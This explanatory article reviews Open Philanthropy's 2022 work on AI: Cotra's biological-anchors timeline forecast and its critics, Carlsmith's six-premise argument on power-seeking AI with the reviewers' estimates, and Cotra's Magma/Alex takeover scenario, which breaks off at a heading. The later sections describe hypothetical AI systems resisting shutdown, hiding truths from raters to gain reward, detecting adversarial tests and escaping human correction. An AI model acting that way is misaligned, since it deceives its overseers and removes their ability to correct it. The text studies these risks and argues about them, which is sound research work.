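# Open Philanthropy's AI worldview investigations in 2022: timelines, power-seeking and takeover

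## The biological anchors forecast and the dispute over it

Open Philanthropy was an American grantmaker with roots in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. It was a leading funder of work on the risks of artificial intelligence. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, put its resources at $20 billion and thought this was probably most of the money in the field. The organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

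In 2022 two Open Philanthropy researchers published work that shaped the debate about when very powerful AI would arrive and whether people would keep control of it. Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI came out in June. Ajeya Cotra published an essay on AI takeover in July, and in August she revised her timelines, meaning her probabilities for when a given level of AI will exist. Open Philanthropy called this kind of research "worldview investigations", which are studies of the large, contestable beliefs that determine which causes it funds and how heavily.

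The forecasting side of this work began with a draft report on transformative AI (TAI) that Cotra circulated in 2020. She defined TAI as software that affects the world as much as the industrial revolution did, which she measured by economic growth about ten times faster than today's. The world economy doubles roughly every 25 years, she told Daniel Filan in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), and with TAI it would double every two and a half. She deliberately didn't specify how the software would work internally. TAI is also a little broader than artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual term for a program that can do everything a human can, although most of Cotra's critics wrote about AGI and treated the two as roughly equivalent.

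Open Philanthropy needed a forecast because the timing of TAI affects which grants are worth making. Cotra cared most about whether anyone could make a plausible case, with a probability in the tens of percent, for TAI within 10 to 20 years. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, had written in 2016 that the chance was at least 10% within two decades. If that held up, more money should go to AI relative to other causes, and funders could make more targeted grants, since they would probably already know which institutions and kinds of model mattered. Cotra told Filan that if she had found no plausible story for TAI in the next 30 years, slower investments would have looked better, such as work with high-school students or long efforts to influence political parties.

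### From brains to a date

Forecasters had compared computers with brains before. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Earlier forecasters asked when a computer as powerful as a brain would become cheap. Cotra thought this left out the main expense, which is finding the program that makes such a computer intelligent. In machine learning, that search is the training run.

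Her first step is nonetheless to estimate how much computation the brain performs, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations by a computer). Carlsmith had studied this question in an earlier report. Cotra's central estimate is roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, because the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP. The brain has about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so processes inside neurons would change the total only if they required an enormous amount of computation. Cotra then multiplied by ten, because human designs tend to be worse than nature's (cameras are still worse than eyes), and arrived at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for a transformative model.

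The second step turns the size of a model into the cost of training it. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used this formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per second of its own experience, and P is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. K × P^α is the number of examples a model of that size needs; in Cotra's worked figures, K is about 1,700 and α is 0.8. H, the effective horizon length, is how much subjective time a model must work through before it gets one useful piece of feedback.

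Cotra's example is a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. If the model has 3 billion parameters, runs at 10¹¹ FLOP per second and needs an hour of play per piece of feedback, training it takes about 65 billion hours of play. That amounts to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost roughly $200 million in 2020.

H was her largest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, and the estimate of training compute scales in proportion to H. The horizon could be short if training consists mostly of predicting what comes next, where feedback arrives with every word. The argument for a long horizon is that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution selected for that ability over whole generations, so telling a slightly better learner from a slightly worse one might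 take months or years of subjective time. Engineers could shorten this by rewarding steps that human judges recognise as promising, or by training short pieces of reasoning and chaining them together.

Cotra split the range into three neural-network anchors and added three based on other biological quantities. She weighted each anchor by her probability that it describes the smallest amount of training compute that would work with 2020 methods.

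| Anchor | What sets the training computation | Median FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight | Assumed algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, times about 1,000 | 10²⁸ | 5% | Halves every 3.5 years, up to 100-fold |
| Short horizon | Roughly brain-scale network, feedback about every 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% | Halves every 3 years, up to 100-fold |
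| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, feedback over years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | Halves every 3 years, up to 1,000-fold |
| Medium horizon | Roughly brain-scale network, feedback about every 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | Halves every 2 years, up to 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | Roughly brain-scale network, feedback about once a year | 10³⁸ | 15% | Halves every 2 years, up to 10,000-fold |
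| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first animals with neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | Halves every 2 years, up to 100,000-fold |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% | – |

Cotra's evolution figure comes from a crude calculation. She multiplied about 10¹⁶ seconds of animal history by 10²⁵ FLOP per second, taking the average ancestor to be something like a nematode worm. The lifetime anchor starts from only 10²⁴ FLOP, about ten times what the largest training run of 2019 had used. She gave it little weight because, if so little computation were enough, some rich company would probably have built a transformative model already, or at least made a great deal of money trying. For the same reason, she trimmed the low end of every distribution.

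The third step projects three trends. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it hit 1% of the largest national economy's output. The third trend is algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Her main evidence was a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for TAI, because nobody can optimise directly for a model that nobody has yet trained. She said that she had spent less time on this input than on any other (reprinted in Alexander 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*).

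Cotra then derived the year by comparing the computation that training requires with what a developer could afford. A 2020 dollar bought at most about 10¹⁷ FLOP. Ten price halvings by 2045 would multiply that a thousandfold, so a few hundred billion dollars would buy a few times 10³¹ FLOP. For the medium-horizon anchor, if algorithmic progress reached its thousandfold limit by then, the training requirement would fall from 3 × 10³⁴ to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, making training affordable in the mid-2040s. Cotra made this comparison for the whole weighted distribution, and for the "none of these" case she assumed no TAI this century.

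Cotra's forecast gave TAI about a 15% chance by 2036 and a 50% chance by about 2050. She recalled these figures in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra 2022), where she moved the median to about 2040. Alexander's review puts the forecast for 2100 at almost 80%. Strictly speaking, these are probabilities that enough computation for TAI will be affordable. Cotra expected them to overstate the chance of TAI in the next few years, when data or testing might delay developers, and to understate it late in the century, by which time someone would probably have found another route.

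### Whether biology constrains engineers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, attacked the whole approach in December 2021. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is largely an imagined dialogue with past forecasters and with Open Philanthropy. He argued that the computation used by a brain, or by evolution, is a very poor guide to what a machine built on other principles will need. Moravec had assumed that a brain's worth of hardware would be enough. A later forecaster had used evolution's computation as the guide, which Yudkowsky thought showed only what it takes to build a mind without knowing how minds work. He argued that Cotra's figures applied to the methods of 2020, and that the first AGI might not even have the properties they measure. If AGI came in 2040, he wrote, it would come by "some route that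 you don't know how to take". Since people would be looking hard for such routes, he expected them to find one well before 2050.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky (2021) answered that Cotra had never assumed deep learning would be the path. She reasoned that once developers can afford one expensive path, somebody will probably get there by that path or a cheaper one. On this reading, the brute-force estimate is a "soft upper bound" on the date, and a new paradigm would only bring the date forward. He added that deep learning had produced most of the previous decade's breakthroughs, so there was little reason to be confident that something else would replace it by 2040.

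The bound holds only if the expensive approach would eventually work, and Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed about that. Yudkowsky thought it probably would not. He suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to Cotra's "human" size would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to that architecture was a strong contender, given decades of further innovation. Events since then have supported Karnofsky's view. Looking back in 2026, Alexander finds that the gains since 2020 came from computation and that there has been no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky described.

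Yudkowsky's practical conclusion has held up better. He claimed that either deep learning would succeed early or something else would arrive before 2050, and Alexander judges that the first is coming true. Karnofsky's defence of the report as an upper bound also concedes more than it seems to. An upper bound gives no reason to expect TAI *around* 2050, yet Cotra had offered her numbers as a rough central estimate because she thought the reasons for earlier and later dates roughly cancelled out. Karnofsky granted that the report gave people who had short timelines on other grounds no reason to change their minds.

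Yudkowsky's second, more mocking charge was that the report fit "Platt's law", named after the writer Charles Platt, which holds that AI forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra had forecast 2050 in her 2020 report. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts fit the law only loosely. His own median was about 2060, and people he knew had read the same report and come away with medians of 15 years or less. He also thought Moravec's 1988 forecast looked impressively good for its kind. This is a fair answer to the charge of a fixed thirty-year habit, but it also implies that readers could get very different dates from the model by choosing different inputs.

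Alexander reviewed the exchange in February 2022 in a piece he called "A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work", echoing Yudkowsky's subtitle, "The Trick That Never Works". He has since written that he found the method "deeply unintuitive" at the time.

### Moore's law and the growth inputs

Other critics accepted the framework but disputed its inputs. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that the forecast's elaborate treatment of anchors rested on one assumption, that Moore's law (the long fall in the price of computation) would continue. If it does, developers will eventually have enough computation for almost anything, even a rerun of evolution, and the choice of anchor matters much less than it seems to. Alexander replied that every forecast has background conditions, and that given this one, the model is still useful for estimating when developers will have enough. He conceded,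 though, that a complicated model can depend on one or two parameters that its author gave little attention.

Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI forecasting, made the complaint precise. Cotra had spread her uncertainty about the computation TAI requires over some 22 orders of magnitude, but she used single best guesses for hardware prices, spending and algorithms, so her final probabilities did not reflect uncertainty about growth. Barnett (2022), in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, also thought it too optimistic to assume that hardware prices would halve every 2.5 years for half a century, since the recent pace had been closer to 3.5 years. In March 2022 he added on Twitter that the high probability of TAI this century came from assuming that fast progress in both hardware and algorithms would last for many decades.

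Karnofsky (2022), in *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, pointed to a conservative run in Cotra's report. It used the 3.5-year figure, capped hardware gains at a factor of 10,000 and made several other inputs more pessimistic, yet still gave a 50% chance of TAI by 2100. Of the six anchors, only the evolution anchor gave a lower probability. Karnofsky also expected developers to put more effort into software if hardware stalled. This answers the claim that slower chips alone would push TAI into the next century. It does not address Barnett's statistical point, which also implies that a model with fixed growth rates understates the chance of an early arrival. Cotra turned out to have underestimated algorithmic progress more than any other input.

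The economist David Roodman reviewed a draft for Open Philanthropy in April 2020. His main criticism, in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, was of Cotra's "ecumenical" approach, which averages over frameworks that contradict one another. Alexander notes, however, that the extremes roughly cancel, and that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would barely change the forecast.

### Whether the search would succeed

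Jennifer Lin's *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (2022) challenged the report's upper bound most forcefully. It won $20,000 in a contest for criticism of effective altruism. Lin gave reasons to doubt that the architectures of 2022 would scale to AGI, then questioned the evolution anchor, which is supposed to hold even if they do not. She argued that evolution found intelligence by searching a particular space of possible brains. To repeat the search, engineers would first have to specify a space of algorithms that contains a general intelligence and is small enough to search with the amount of computation evolution used, and nobody knows how to do that.

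Cotra was optimistic because machine learning had already matched some evolved abilities, such as recognising objects, with a minute fraction of the computation evolution used, and because natural selection was wasteful, with populations far larger than the search needed and a very noisy signal of fitness. These are good reasons to think a well-posed search would need less computation than evolution did. They are a weaker answer to Lin, who doubts whether anyone can pose such a search.

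A commenter on the review thought the disagreement came down to intuition about whether the brain has some special architecture that such a search could not reach. By the commenter's account, this felt about 50% likely to Lin and 10% to Cotra, and the commenter found even 5% generous. If the six anchors together deserve 50% instead of 90%, and nothing else changes, the chance of TAI by 2100 drops from almost 80% to about 44%, and the median moves past 2100. In the report, Cotra considered 25% for "none of these" defensible but could not see how anyone would defend 50%.

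## Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and its reviewers, June 2022

Cotra forecast when developers could afford TAI. Her colleague Joseph Carlsmith asked whether people would keep control of such systems once they existed. His report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) laid out a six-step argument that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 and gave a probability for each step. An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise.

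Carlsmith made the draft public in April 2021, with an overall estimate of about 5%. Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review it, and most of them wrote their reviews that year, so they were mostly responding to the 5% estimate. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the individual steps. He posted the report to arXiv on 16 June 2022. Other writers have since adopted its step-by-step structure. For example, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) maps its claims onto Carlsmith's steps. Carlsmith later condensed the argument into a book chapter, published in 2025, which keeps the same six premises.

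### The six premises

The argument is about what Carlsmith called APS systems, which have three properties. They have *advanced capabilities*, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They engage in *agentic planning*, meaning that they use a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And they have *strategic awareness*, meaning that their models are good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people.

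AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, makes plans but lacks strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the board. A language model that writes out a business plan on request doesn't count as an agentic planner unless it produces the plan to advance some objective. A system also doesn't need to be AGI to qualify, since one that excelled only at hacking still could.

Carlsmith's premises, with his 2021 probabilities, are:

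1. **Timelines (65%).** By 2070 it will be possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. **Incentives (80%).** There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. **Alignment difficulty (40%).** It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways if deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. **High-impact failures (65%).** Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
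5. **Disempowerment (40%).** This will grow until roughly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. **Catastrophe (95%).** That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so the chance of all six is their product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The cumulative probability is 21% after the third premise, 14% after the fourth and 5% after the fifth. Carlsmith considered the figures rough. With his low and high guesses for each premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that don't fit the six premises exactly.

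Carlsmith spent little time on the first premise, for which he relied partly on Cotra's model. He gave the second premise 80%, mainly because planning and strategic awareness are useful, since running a company or a research programme seems to require both. Training might also produce them even if developers didn't want them. The remaining 20% came mostly from the possibility that collections of specialised programs could do the same work without amounting to an APS system. He noted that people have a poor record of predicting which human abilities a machine will need for a given task.

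### Why systems might seek power, and why people might deploy them

The third premise depends on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would all find power useful and so tend to seek it. In Carlsmith's version, if an APS system sometimes misbehaves by planning strategically toward an objective its designers didn't intend, then by default we should expect it to seek power in unintended ways in at least some circumstances. Staying switched on, keeping its current goals and acquiring resources would all help it achieve almost any objective, and a strategically aware planner could notice this.

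Carlsmith's example of harmful misbehaviour without power-seeking is a system running an electricity grid that, in certain storms, supplies only one of two towns. The damage is limited because the system isn't trying to acquire more computers or stop engineers from removing it. As evidence that agents can learn to seek resources, he cited an OpenAI experiment in which programs played hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The hiders were rewarded only for staying unseen, but they learned to seize blocks and ramps and lock them in place. He acknowledged that the environment was very simple and that nobody had tried to discourage this behaviour.

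Many people don't seem to seek power, which looks like a counterexample. Carlsmith replied that this reflects their circumstances. Few people think it's worth devoting their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

Designers could avoid the problem by giving systems the right objectives, but Carlsmith saw two obstacles. First, they usually have to train on a measurable proxy for what they want, and a system strongly optimised for the proxy can fail to do what they want. One system, rewarded for hitting green blocks along a boat-race course, learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Second, training finds systems that perform well, but it doesn't directly set their objectives. If every maze in training has a green arrow at its exit, a program might learn to look for green arrows, and it will go wrong when someone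 moves the arrow. Cotra gave a more detailed account of how training could produce such systems in her July 2022 essay.

Carlsmith thought it would be very difficult to build a system that never seeks power on any possible input. He gave the third premise a probability of only 40% because developers just need a system to behave well on the inputs it actually receives. They could restrict its abilities, shorten the time horizon of its goals, monitor it or reward cooperation. Each of these has drawbacks, and many would have to keep working as systems became more capable. He also thought that ordinary testing would expose many failures, unless a system understood the tests and behaved well to pass them.

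To support the fourth premise, Carlsmith had to explain why anyone would deploy a dangerous system. He worried about systems that are extremely useful and behave well in testing, and didn't expect companies to sell robots that obviously malfunction. He compared the systems to a species of engineered chimpanzee, smarter than humans, that would design vaccines and win elections in return for food and entertainment. Even people who knew that the chimpanzees would seize power under some conditions would find it hard to do without them, especially if their rivals were already using them. As more groups gained the ability to build APS systems, the chance that at least one would be reckless or overconfident would rise. Carlsmith left 35% for doubt because people would have strong incentives to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake, and because he expected smaller failures to give warning first.

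### The reviewers' estimates

Open Philanthropy published 12 reviews. It added Eli Lifland's in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023. Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo are forecasters, and Nate Soares headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace are philosophers. Neel Nanda is an AI safety researcher, Ben Garfinkel works on AI governance, and Leopold Aschenbrenner said he was less familiar with the AI debate. The table lists each named reviewer's overall estimate and the premise on which they differed most, by ratio, from Carlsmith.

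| Reviewer | Catastrophe by 2070 | Largest difference from Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Soares | Over 77% | Disempowerment and catastrophe combined: 95% against 20%* |
| Kokotajlo | 65% | Disempowerment: 95% against 40% |
| Lifland | 30% | Disempowerment: 80% against 40% |
| Levinstein | 12% | Alignment difficulty: 65% against 40% |
| Nanda | 9% | Alignment difficulty: 70% against 40% |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | High-impact failures: 40% against 65% |
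| Wallace | 2% | Timelines: 10% against 65% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | Timelines: 25% against 65% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | Alignment difficulty: 15% against 40% |
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | Alignment difficulty: 0.1% against 40% |

*Soares used a three-premise version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix.

The two anonymous reviewers, a software engineer and an academic computer scientist, gave 2% and less than 0.001%. A few numbers account for the most extreme estimates. Thorstad put alignment difficulty at 0.1% and disempowerment at 0.5%. With Carlsmith's figures for those two premises, his total would be about 0.7%, more than 30,000 times higher. Wallace, by contrast, thought a trillion-dollar failure almost certain if the first three premises held, but gave APS systems only a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070. He also suspected that engineers would have to understand an AI's goals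 before they could build an APS system, in which case progress on capability would bring some progress on alignment.

### Whether multiplying six numbers biases the answer

Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), gave probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% for the premises in the three-premise version of the argument. The resulting 77% still seemed a little low to him, which he attributed to the "multi-stage fallacy", in which people don't fully imagine the earlier premises being true when they estimate the later ones, and hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90% can reach at most 53% after six premises, however good the argument.

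Lifland made the related complaint that asking how likely a particular set of systems is to disempower humanity makes it easy to forget how many developers there will be. He preferred to ask how the world could reach a state in which nobody deploys such a system, which looks much harder to achieve. Carlsmith agreed that this state matters, but thought a broader focus on good outcomes would bring in too many other questions, including human misuse of AI and unrelated risks.

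Carlsmith had anticipated the multi-stage problem. The three-premise version in his appendix gives 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20, again about 5%, and he restated the argument as a series of ways things could go well. He conceded that these checks are weak evidence, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to make his figures consistent. He also pointed out that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to happen.

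Kokotajlo's answers allow a better test, because he gave an overall estimate that differs from the product of his premises:

0.77 × 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.44

Kokotajlo's stated figure was 65%, about one and a half times as high. The gap fits the multi-stage objection, which he shared, but doesn't prove it. Some of the gap could come from disasters outside the six premises, and he also argued for giving some weight to people more pessimistic than himself. Multiplying Carlsmith's 5% by the same factor would raise it only to about 8%, so most of the difference between their estimates comes from the probabilities they gave the premises, especially the one about whether humanity could recover after a trillion-dollar failure.

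### Whether instrumental convergence has enough support

In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel called Carlsmith's report much clearer than almost all other writing on the subject, but found its treatment of instrumental convergence the least convincing part. He was wary of describing alignment as giving a system the right "objectives", since the word may not describe future AI well. He also thought it plausible that developers could simply train systems not to seek power.

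Garfinkel's most specific doubt was about modular systems. Large projects such as the International Space Station depend on thousands of people and many pieces of software, and AI might automate this work with a similar network. If so, the risk would come from how the parts interact, and comparisons with human psychology or evolution would be less useful than comparisons with institutions. Carlsmith agreed that this could matter. He wrote that Google is an agent in some sense, but that anyone who predicted its behaviour as if it were a very large human would often be wrong. He was less sure that modularity would remove the difficulty, because if engineers can't program basic mental tasks by hand, much of the important work will still happen inside trained components that they don't understand.

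Thorstad's review asked for a more positive argument that instrumental convergence is true. He returned to the subject in a later paper. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separated three claims that are easy to run together:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would therefore pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

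The first claim doesn't imply the second, because agents have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad do many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The third claim is much stronger still, and he argued that the best-known mathematical results on power-seeking don't establish it. One result, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and assumes almost nothing about how designers choose a system's rewards. Thorstad also objected that these models describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand or care about the reasons not to.

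This is a strong criticism of the theorems, but it weakens Carlsmith's argument less. He cited a theorem of this kind only as a formal version of similar reasoning, and he called instrumental convergence an empirical claim that could turn out false. He had also named it as one of the places where his concepts were most likely to mislead. His argument also doesn't require any single system to seek total control, because many systems that each take some power could leave people with almost none.

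Thorstad's bank example is harder to answer. A person who declines to rob a bank has scruples that outweigh the money, and developers will try to train similar scruples into their systems. Carlsmith's case therefore depends on whether that training would hold in unfamiliar circumstances, where the system has much more to gain. His examples of training gone wrong make failure plausible but don't show how common it would be in capable systems. A 40% estimate for the third premise roughly reflects that uncertainty, and Thorstad's 0.1% is hard to justify from the same evidence.

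### Whether people could correct the failures

The fifth premise concerns what happens after systems have started taking power. Carlsmith expected "warning shots", early failures that people notice and contain, and he thought these might lead to recalls, new laws or international agreements, but he didn't think they would necessarily be enough. Training that punishes a system for lying may teach it to tell only lies that nobody detects, and more capable systems would make fewer visible mistakes whether or not their aims had improved. He also pointed to climate change, which governments have failed to solve decades after scientists began to agree on it.

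Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, thought correction would be much easier. He argued that human society already contains powerful agents with bad or selfish aims, such as China and Amazon, and that they keep one another in check. A rogue AI would face rival AIs, specialised cyber-defence programs and armies. It would also need enormous computing power, and governments could intercept chip shipments or bomb data centres. He thought a takeover would require either a sudden jump in one system's abilities or years of deception by many systems at once. He added that societies are already cautious about new technology, recalling that regulators had paused a Covid vaccine over extremely rare side effects.

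Carlsmith answered that competition between AIs doesn't by itself protect people. Humans constantly compete and no single human rules the world, but chimpanzees still have very little power. Competition helps only if people and the AIs they can control remain strong enough to take part. He also thought that failures could be correlated without any conspiracy, because if nobody has worked out how to align APS systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. He added that controlling chips would help less than Aschenbrenner supposed, because training uses far more computation than running the finished system.

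He did concede that with many competing systems, he expected complicated bargaining between humans and AIs instead of a united AI side, and he found this reassuring. But any arrangement that left the alignment problem unsolved still seemed to him a temporary fix. On this point the two disagree mainly about time. Aschenbrenner's optimism is reasonable if checks and balances hold for a decade or two while researchers use weaker AI to solve alignment, but if capabilities advance faster than that, the balance he describes may not last long enough.

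Soares expected the balance to fail quickly. He thought a system with good enough reasoning could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, perhaps by designing microscopic machines that kill people, and that a design 90% of the way to working might have almost none of the effect. Carlsmith wasn't convinced that ability would arrive so abruptly, since the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and improved gradually. But in his reply to Aschenbrenner, he allowed that few systems might be both dangerous enough to frighten the world into a global halt and weak enough to stop.

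Aschenbrenner also halved the probability of the final premise, to 50%. He reasoned that people would fight hard against an AI with terrible goals, so one that succeeded would probably be only slightly misaligned, for example by maximising economic output while neglecting opera. Carlsmith thought it more likely that people would lose because they couldn't stop the system, in which case its success would be little evidence of whether its goals were good.

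### The superforecasters

The published reviewers were a small group, and many already worked on AI risk, a source of bias that Carlsmith also worried about in his own circle. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for a review by superforecasters, people with strong measured track records on short-range questions. Twenty-one of them took part between August and October 2022. They first worked alone, then challenged one another's views on a shared platform, and Good Judgment collected final forecasts in spring 2023.

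The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises of his argument, with median estimates of 80% for timelines, 90% for incentives and 58% for alignment difficulty. Their medians for the last three were much lower than his, at 25% for high-impact failures, 5% for disempowerment and 40% for catastrophe. Multiplying the first four figures gives about a 10% chance of a trillion-dollar failure by 2070, close to the 14% implied by Carlsmith's numbers. They disagreed most about whether such a failure would end in disempowerment, which Carlsmith thought eight times as likely as the superforecasters did.

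The superforecasters' six medians multiply to about 0.2%, but their median for the whole argument was 1%. The gap may be another sign of the multi-stage problem. It may also be partly statistical, since the product of medians need not equal the median of the individual products. On separate questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Carlsmith wondered whether the difference in definitions could justify an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070 but only a 40% chance of AGI.

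Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only somewhat. The forecasters' written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how far success at short-range forecasting carries over to questions about 2070. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did. The sixth premise seemed to him largely a question of ethics, so he saw less reason to defer to forecasters on it. But replacing their 40% on that premise with his 95% would raise the product of their probabilities only to about 0.5%, so most of the disagreement is about what will happen rather than about ethics.

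## Cotra's argument that the easiest path leads to AI takeover, July 2022

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, published in July 2022, Cotra followed an imaginary model from its first training data to an AI takeover, meaning a possibly violent uprising or coup by AI systems. Carlsmith had argued that training could give AI systems goals their designers never chose, but he hadn't followed any one system through its training.

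Her claim is conditional. She argued that misaligned AI is more likely than not to take over if three assumptions all hold:

- **Racing forward.** AI companies train the most powerful models they can, and don't pause before those models could defeat all of humanity.
- **HFDT scales far.** Human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT) is Cotra's name for training one powerful model on many tasks by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The scores come from human judgments and other measures. The assumption is that bigger models and harder tasks will eventually turn this method into AI that can advance frontier science by itself.
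- **Naive safety effort.** Companies work hard on everyday safety, but take only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover.

Cotra considered the HFDT assumption plausible, though she didn't defend it in the essay. She adopted the other two to simplify the discussion, because arguments about takeover tended to turn into arguments about how people would respond to warning signs, but she feared that both might come true. She expected that if very powerful AI is possible, someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, would race to build it, and everyone else would feel pressure to get there first. She also said she wasn't confident of even the conditional claim. Because her "more likely than not" depends on these assumptions, it isn't comparable with Carlsmith's 5% or 10%, which allow for people trying to prevent a disaster.

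### Magma and Alex

In Cotra's scenario, a company called Magma wants a model called Alex to do everything a scientist can do at a computer. Magma first trains Alex to predict what comes next in text, video and other data, then to imitate what people do on computers. It then uses reinforcement learning to train Alex on a wide range of tasks, including maths puzzles, games, software and business advice. Human evaluators score most of Alex's work, though they sometimes rely on an automatic measure such as the score in a game.

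Developers had already used all of these techniques by 2022. Cotra thought a team with enough computing power and money could start such a project right away, since only the scale and variety of the training would be new. She left out methods that nobody had used successfully on a leading model, such as giving feedback on a model's internal computation or using AI in advanced ways to help people supervise models.

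Magma's researchers also look for situations in which Alex lies or causes harm, penalise the behaviour, and use new examples to check that it has stopped. Cotra expected this to work on problems like prejudiced speech or deleting a customer's code. Eventually Magma would be unable to devise a test that showed Alex misbehaving, and a company that cared about safety in general would feel that releasing the model was responsible.

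By then Alex would have high situational awareness, meaning it would understand what it is, how Magma trains it and who oversees it. GPT-3 could say that OpenAI made it but couldn't reliably predict text describing its own design. Cotra compared Alex to a college student who knows how a professor's politics affect the grading of essays. Alex would work with human evaluators every day and do machine-learning research itself, so hiding these facts from it would destroy much of its commercial value.

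Cotra's scenario involves a single giant training run and a clean break between the lab and the outside world. She often imagined it happening in the late 2020s. She thought slower progress was more likely, with many specialised models that keep learning while in use, but she thought her argument would mostly still apply.

### Why honesty would lose points

Alex's evaluators reward what looks good to them, and sometimes they are wrong. Cotra imagined the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would earn more reward by hiding the discovery than by reporting it. She called this "playing the training game", which means doing whatever earns the most reward, even when the model knows its trainers intended something else.

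Karnofsky's plain-language companion piece, *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, gives a smaller example. He had once published a post arguing that relations between the sexes were bad before agriculture. He imagines that the post was wrong and that he asks a model about the subject during training. The model gives the correct answer with good evidence, and Karnofsky, feeling defensive, marks it down. When it switches to the answer he believes, he marks it up.

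As a hypothetical example, suppose a rater holds false beliefs on 2 of every 100 questions. A model that always tells the truth gets good marks on 98, while one that says what the rater believes gets good marks on all 100. Karnofsky considered having a panel check some of the answers. If the panel corrects one of the rater's two errors but shares the other, the honest model scores 99, while a model that says what the panel believes still scores 100. Even with a perfect panel, the two models would only tie, and Cotra pointed out that equal scores would not lead training to favor honesty.

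The comparison assumes that the second model predicts its judges' beliefs without mistakes. If it misjudged the original rater's beliefs on three questions, it would score 97 and the honest model would score higher. So the argument has little force for a weak model and grows stronger as models get better at predicting people.

Cotra thought other standard safety measures would fail in the same way. In adversarial training, developers build artificial situations in which lying seems to benefit the model, then penalise it for lying. This makes lying riskier, but it also rewards the model for working out whether a situation is one of these traps. Asking Alex to explain its decisions rewards explanations that evaluators find convincing. Cotra expected developers to keep using these measures because they would make Alex behave better nearly all the time. To remove the incentive to deceive altogether,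 Magma would have to ensure that Alex never saw a case in training where it could tell that deception would benefit it, even though Alex would understand many things its trainers didn't.

### From deception to takeover

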